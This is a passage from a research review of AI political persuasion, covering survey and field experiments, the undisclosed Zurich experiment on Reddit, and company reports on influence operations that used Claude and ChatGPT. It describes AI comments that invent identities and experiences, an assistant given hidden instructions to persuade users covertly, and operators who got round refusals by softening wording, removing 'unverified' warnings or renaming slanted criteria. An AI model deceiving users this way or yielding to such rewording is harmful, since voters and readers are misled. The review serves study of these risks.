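This does not mean that the false claims were what persuaded people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who co-wrote both the UK study and the study of voters, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade by telling one model to make information up. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage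 points.

Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by about 5 percentage points, without making the models less persuasive. A developer could therefore sometimes improve accuracy without giving up persuasion, though someone who cares only about persuasion has little reason to try.

Chatbots arguing for one political side can also make more errors than those arguing for the other. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's claims were much less accurate than the pro-Harris one's, although both had instructions to stick to facts. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they had 12 other models write opening replies. An AI model also did this fact-checking. To test its verdicts, they showed 80 of them to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots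 for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in the other countries as well. Voters who consulted opposing chatbots could therefore pick up different false beliefs, which is one way persuasion could contribute to epistemic fragmentation.

### AI against expert humans

None of these results shows whether a skilled person could have done just as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten UK policy statements and then exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

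The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to concentrate on information. The researchers also tried to give the humans a good chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let the debaters choose the ten policies. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the randomly chosen laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

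| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

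AI was more persuasive on all ten policies. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group.

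The coached debaters were members of the elite group who returned for a second experiment. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points either way, so the coaching may not have helped at all. (The table gives AI's average lead across three experiments, except in the last row. Within the debaters' own experiments, the lead went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.)

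### The information-throughput explanation

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI was more persuasive because it could deliver written information faster.

They tested the idea by slowing some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' speed and limiting their messages to about the same length. AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Because the researchers assigned participants at random to the fast or the slow AI, this is strong evidence that AI's lead depended on speed and length. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

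Hackenburg and colleagues also propose that higher throughput persuades because it allows more factual claims. The restrictions cut AI's average from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 0–100 scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But this analysis compares only 13 group averages, and the groups differed in other ways too.

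The published figures allow a rough check of this mechanism. Increasing the number of claims about threefold, from 12 to 37, added 4.2 points to AI's effect. If equal proportional increases bring equal gains, the coached debaters' 54 per cent increase in claims should have added about 1.6 points. The observed gain of 1.0 point is compatible with that, so the disappointing result of the coaching is not evidence against the mechanism.

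The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters fits this explanation less well. The reported increase implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12, so by the same calculation it should have beaten them by more than 3 points. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps through better reasoning or a better choice of argument. Throughput explains why AI won in this setting, but the number of claims is only part of why throughput matters.

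The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that accuracy is not what makes the claims persuasive. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The chat software may also have exaggerated AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Outside the study, campaign staff could paste in prepared answers and deliver more information per minute.

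For influence operations, the result for the slowed-down AI may matter more than the main comparison. A fake persona that answers with 300 words in under a second would not pass as an ordinary person for long. At human writing speed, it would lose its lead over expert debaters, but an operator could still have a persona as persuasive as a coached debate champion in every conversation, at a small fraction of the cost.

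### Donations

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, which, unlike changed ratings, cost participants money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

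People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the neutral group. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think. But the money was a small windfall, and the canvassers had to type their appeals, so the result is weak evidence about who would raise more on a doorstep.

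### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants from the 2025 study a month after their conversation with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The evidence from American voters is less certain. Lin and colleagues contacted them again more than a month later and reported that about a third of the effect persisted. This figure compares each person's later change with the same person's immediate change, so it does not rely on random assignment. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, the remaining difference in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The follow-up was smaller than the main experiment, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

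The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

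Most of the effect of a single conversation therefore wears off within a year. The remaining effect suggests that some people did change their minds, because people who were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would probably not have kept it up for ten months. None of these studies tested whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add to it.

### What the design leaves open

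The researchers paid participants, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 study, but a campaign would have to get the same attention without paying for it. If 1 per cent of a country's adults had a conversation that moved each by 13 points, the national average would move by 0.13 points. If the effect faded to 1.9 points, as it did after ten months, about 0.02 points would remain. Doubling a model's persuasiveness would only double these figures, whereas reaching half the population instead of 1 per cent would multiply them by 50. This is why Simon, Altay and Mercier can accept that AI persuades well in experiments and still doubt that it will change much in ordinary life.

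The participants did not choose the subject either. In the 2026 study the debaters picked policies on which they expected to argue persuasively, and participants discussed whichever one the researchers gave them. Someone with no interest in rail policy would rarely spend 14 minutes on it voluntarily, while people who do seek out political conversations may have firmer views. (Chatbots can move some firm views, including belief in conspiracy theories, but those experiments also recruited people to talk.)

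All the conversations took place in writing between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to speech or to someone in the room, and that a friend or doctor may have an advantage over a stranger. They also cite studies that found little benefit from video over text, so it is not obvious that humans would be more persuasive than AI in person.

Finally, each participant heard only one side before giving a final rating, even in the election experiments, where the opposing chatbots talked to different people. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other party, the press and their families, who could answer the chatbot's claims or accuse it of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was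 politically biased. Opponents who can't match a chatbot's supply of facts might therefore still reduce its effect by convincing people that it is biased.

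## Field experiments on AI persuasion in ordinary use

Field experiments test persuasion in ordinary settings, where people can ignore the message or hear from the other side. Political scientists used them to study leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits long before chatbots existed, and the results provide a baseline for judging AI persuasion.

### The baseline before AI

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine new ones. In general elections, contact during the last two months persuaded about one voter in 800, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. The evidence was consistent with at most one in 175. The nine new studies tested doorstep conversations, which might be expected to work best, but their average effect was also zero.

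There were exceptions. Contact many months before an election often changed opinions at first, but the effect faded before people voted. In campaigns on ballot measures, contact moved the vote by about 3 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman think this is because late in a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most choose candidates by party label. Ballot measures have no party label. If this is right, AI should also persuade people more easily about obscure policies than about presidential candidates, as it did in the survey experiments.

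Covert campaigns are harder to study because operators don't randomise their targets. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the Russian agency's posts as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already leaned towards Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians.

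Users who received more Russian posts did not move towards Trump. The central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in his vote among these users, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Eady and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and does not prove that the posts had no effect. Their study also could not have detected a very small effect. For opinions on issues and perceived polarisation, they could mostly rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.03 or 0.05. They looked only at Twitter, so their result does not apply to other tactics, such as hacking political opponents' files.

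### An eight-week test of a biased assistant

A chatbot that people consult every day might do better than a leaflet or a stranger's tweet, because they trust it and it can return to a subject for weeks. It might also do worse than the chatbots in survey experiments, because nobody has to discuss politics with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with an assistant they built themselves. (Kalla also co-wrote the study of campaign contact.)

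The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get them used to the assistant.

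The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also had the unmodified assistant. At the end, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view of basic income.

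The assistant had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. A supporter of basic income who asked how AI might affect accountants could get an ordinary answer that ended with a remark about the policy's drawbacks.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions. They also paid all participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to bring up the policy, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent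 of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, but the subject had come up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

| Treatment | Effect on opinions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, average over everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| The same, per person who received the intended argument | 0.068 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |

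The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95 per cent interval 0.000 to 0.069). Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a hypothetical ballot measure. Stealth persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation moved it by 21 points.

Part of the gap arises because 40 per cent of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, the average effect on them would be about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still only a sixth of the overt effect.

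The 0.068 in the table comes from a stricter count, in which Velez and colleagues included only conversations where the assistant argued its assigned side. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Both calculations assume that the instructions influenced people only through the conversations counted. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the instructions also changed the tone of answers about taxes that never mentioned basic income.

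On the stricter count, the overt effect is about ten times the stealth effect for two reasons. Roughly half the stealth group never received the intended argument, and among those who did, it had about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. The second factor is larger, so finding more openings for the argument would not have closed the gap. The sentences that named basic income also came to a median of only 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation.

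But the comparison is somewhat unfair to stealth persuasion, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect per person who received the argument was 0.14. (This subgroup is not random, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.)

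If the overt effect had faded over a month as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' survey experiments, it would have fallen to between 0.13 and 0.15, about twice the stealth effect per person instead of five times. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

It is also unclear whether repetition increases persuasion. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the difference between the two groups would be only about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for this trial to detect. One or two remarks in eight weeks is also too little exposure to test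 repetition well.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun, and a company can't make its users have one. A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice and leave. Even with these restrained instructions, the stealth group was slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and tried to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But their trust in it did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as the others, so the loss of users is still mostly hypothetical.

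The conclusion is convincing for the case the experiment imitated, in which a company secretly tells its chatbot to slip one policy into other conversations. It is less clear how far it extends to other methods, such as training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, or slanting answers on many subjects in the same political direction. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors would have more chances to catch a broader slant, because they could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes. That seems right, provided somebody is running such audits.

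The effect was probably larger than it would be in a presidential race because the study focused on a single, little-discussed policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues, and the studies of campaign contact support that expectation.

Small effects could still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 percentage points in 2016, which is less than the 1-point shift they estimated for their imaginary ballot measure. But that estimate is uncertain, and it applies to people whose assistant argued against their own view. An assistant that favoured one candidate couldn't convert people who already supported that candidate, so its effect on the total vote would be smaller. A company might still think even a tiny average effect worth having, because a hidden instruction costs almost nothing to apply to every user, whereas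 a campaign pays for each leaflet and doorstep visit.

### When users raise the subject themselves

A user who asks about a subject gives a biased assistant an opening to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested this in a pilot during the first four weeks by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to stress the mental health benefits of social media, steer web searches towards favourable evidence and cite the sources it found. For the others, it had instructions to give both sides. The pilot therefore tested something close to a biased search summary.

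The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, five times the stealth effect in the main experiment. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable, at 0.03, after about nine. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so it warrants a little less confidence than the main result.

One survey question asked whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health, so it measured a belief about expert opinion rather than a policy preference. People who had used the biased version agreed less, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and still by about 0.1 eight weeks later. Two people could have asked the same assistant the same question and come away with different impressions of what scientists think, without knowing that they had been given different answers. This is a small, measured case of epistemic fragmentation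 in both the narrow and the wide sense.

The risk from biased answers therefore depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own assistant, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations concerned the midterms. There were 3,160 participants, so more than half of them never discussed the midterms with it.

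These percentages make political use look rarer than it is, because they are shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week and touches on politics in 5.75 per cent of them does so about once every twelve days. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.01 per cent would be 10,000 requests for voting advice a day.

Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for people who want to argue about immigration, but less so for people who ask whom to vote for in a race they know nothing about, since they presumably have not decided yet. An experiment that followed such people, giving some a biased assistant and others a balanced one, would be more informative about elections than either the main experiment or the pilot.

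### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers can also get around the shortage of openings by finding people who are already asking for arguments. A University of Zurich team did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award the commenter a "delta".

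The team described its method and first results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary. Accounts run by the researchers replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that AI had written the comments. For each post, a language model wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it went up. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment:

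| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic, based only on the post | 17% |
| Personalised, using the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts | 18% |
| Written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Comments by ordinary users, for comparison | 3% |

The team told the forum's moderators about the trial in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April, in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They objected that the team had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and had experimented on people without their consent. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved "values based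 arguments", and the team switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who thought the study had damaged the forum: "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team later decided not to publish.

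### What the Reddit comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments with the help of a language model. It found that 43 per cent claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Ninety-three per cent disagreed with or corrected the poster, although 73 per cent also conceded a point.

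Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier research on the same forum, which found that most counter-arguments by people made no claim to authority. They did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics or from how each study classified comments.

Some of Jaidka and Ahmed's categories also seem too broad. They report that 46 per cent of comments targeted the poster's identity, but one of their examples mentions only teenagers in general. The figures for invented experience are more informative, because any such claim by an AI account is false. They did not test whether these tactics earned more deltas.

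### Why the Reddit persuasion rates are weak evidence

The AI comments appeared three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but the researchers randomised only which kind of AI comment a post received, not whether a person or an AI replied. They also compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever ordinary users wrote, including hasty replies. In a fairer but still non-randomised comparison, the personalised AI comments did better than 98 per cent of experienced users who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

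The team also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later missing from the forum. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would be unusually receptive. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 per cent, less than half the rate for the generic and personalised comments. The two sets of figures don't cover the same comments, so it is hard to know which is more accurate.

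A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion, because a poster can award one for a single good point and keep most of their original opinion. Nobody asked these posters weeks later what they thought. They had chosen to post on a forum where people ask others to challenge their views, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people.

The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a planned instruction under which the model was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Some posters may have been persuaded by a supposed trauma counsellor when the same argument from a stranger would have failed. This is a flaw in a test of how well AI argues, but it makes the experiment more realistic as a test of influence operations, because their operators would also lie about who they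 were.

The comparisons between kinds of AI comment are more reliable, because the researchers did randomise those. Personalisation made no detectable difference, as in the survey experiments. Training a model on successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that imitating persuasive conversations did not help.

The team also reported that no forum user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, and took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. However, according to the moderators' post, Reddit itself had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

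## Case reports of influence operations that used AI

The Zurich team knew which Reddit comments AI had written because it had posted them. People who investigate real influence operations rarely know which posts AI wrote, since these can look like any others. The main exception is the company that runs the model, which can see each account's prompts and the model's responses. Much of what the public knows about how operators use AI therefore comes from reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. These reports are good evidence of what operators try to do but weaker evidence of whether they succeed.

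### How companies find operations in their logs

A social media platform usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may notice it earlier, while the operators are still planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. Anthropic trains automated systems to flag requests for help with this work. Its investigators also follow tips: All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenary group, led them to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI led them to one in Kenya with a tip about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

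Logs can also reveal who the operators are and how they work, because people tell a chatbot things they would not post in public. The users of three Iranian accounts hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. In the campaign about American data centres, the operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which gave OpenAI a description of their goals and methods.

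The company that runs a chatbot can't see where material goes after it leaves the chatbot. Investigators must search public sites for matching text, or rely on platforms and outside researchers. Anthropic, for example, found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output word for word. If an operator rewrites the text or posts it in a private group, the search may find nothing. The reports are therefore more reliable about what operators produced than about who saw it.

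### The Breakout Scale

Both companies use the Breakout Scale to grade how far an operation spread. Nimmo (2020) designed it for investigators comparing operations that are still running. He argued that investigators can't measure changes in opinion at that stage, but they can track whether a message has moved from the community where the operator planted it into new ones.

| Category | What it means | An example from Nimmo |
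|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign against protesters in 2017, which produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, which reacted only to one another |
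| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the mainstream media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's preparations for the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
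| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose chairwoman resigned after the leaks |

A rating describes an operation at one moment. According to Nimmo, Russia's Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016 but was no longer achieving breakout by November 2018.

The scale also counts hostile attention. A newspaper that debunks a claim still carries it to new readers, so the coverage can raise the operation's rating. A high rating does not guarantee a large audience, because a call for violence is rated Category Six however few people respond. In May 2016 the Russian agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and about 60 attended the other.

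### Influence for hire

The French advertising agency behind the 70 false newsrooms mainly wanted to publish a large volume of articles, so its software sent Claude standard instructions that fixed each article's format, length and number of links. The agency designed the articles to rank high in search results. Besides giving the same story opposite slants, it had Claude add politics to stories that had none and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

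The network published about 127 articles per site on average. Only 318 of its 8,913 articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, but for a time its page on that country was the most popular in the network. The network's followers included fake personas tied to the country, so the page's popularity is weak evidence that real people read it.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, sold something closer to a complete campaign. Anthropic linked it to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia, whose operators controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operators used Claude to write the software that ran the accounts and to build a voter-targeting system, which they loaded with census data and millions of voter records. They planned messages about race, religion and royalty across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. AI also increased their output, but it contributed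 more by doing the work of a software team and a campaign planner.

The Malaysian operators also ran a false news site. Claude rewrote local journalism for it, and the site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media as independent Malaysian reporting. This practice, called source laundering, hides where a claim came from by passing it through other outlets or invented authors. The operators also produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, including one involving a document it had identified as political defamation, but the operators then softened their wording and continued.

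One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operators' own tools. A client would have had the same difficulty. A firm that sells influence can therefore stay in business without persuading any voters if it impresses its customers with numbers that its own fake accounts produced.

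OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre comics probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to create comments, images and personas. Some posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy. This was an attempt to reach a real person's audience. They also used ChatGPT to help write and edit work reports on how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

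The Kenyan case was much simpler. One person used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. The same workflow produced promotional tweets for shops. These cases fit Goldstein and colleagues' prediction that marketing agencies would take up this work.

### State broadcasters and a radio station

Four other accounts belonged to people who supplied material to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor produced Latin American Spanish text for Sputnik en Español. A state-media employee produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least some of them aired.

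Newsrooms that already had editors and audiences used Claude to translate and sub-edit. Anthropic concluded that Claude helped one employee produce far more than that person could have alone.

Sputnik and RT openly belong to the Russian state, but the former editor of Sputnik Moldova made their claims seem independently confirmed by spreading the same story through several Russian and Moldovan outlets. A reader who checked the story against a second outlet would have become more confident in it without good reason. The stories included fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. In one case tied to a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

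The operation in the Central African Republic used AI for internal management as well as content. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, supplied anti-French and pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a branch of Wagner's influence network that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over.

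The operator also had Claude write job descriptions, a dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored the staff's articles against criteria that Claude had written, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. Claude refused to name real people as militants in order to provoke security action against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

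Musser's cost model covers only writing posts, so it leaves out this kind of help. A foreign operator who must supervise local journalists needs managers as well as writers, and a language model can do part of both jobs. Anthropic's figures don't show how much money or time this saved.

### False think tanks and false journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a think tank called the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts that promoted the institute and its "sovereignty index", a ranking that favoured Russia over Western countries. One user also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries.

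OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles, which ChatGPT did not write, and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to false authors. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another text mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because someone had machine-translated a Slavic word for "traffic light". The operation therefore seemed authoritative mostly because it copied real scholars, which doesn't require a language model.

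*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also judged the institute's reach to be modest. The institute disputed the newspaper Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

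OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covered two more ambitious cases, a Russian one in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America. They ran it through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles and paid its researchers salaries. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

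According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the centre's output was original research by these employees. Any credibility it earned therefore can't be attributed to AI alone. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to translate and edit, and to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

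The claims that reached the news came from hoaxes, not from the centre's research. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Bolivian government denied the claim.

In the same month, by their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Peru and emailed schools in Lima. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose legacy divides Ukrainians and Poles. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that matching stories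 appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The operators' reports are also unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Operators have the same reason to exaggerate to their superiors as influence-for-hire firms do to their clients, and ChatGPT made the reports easier to write.

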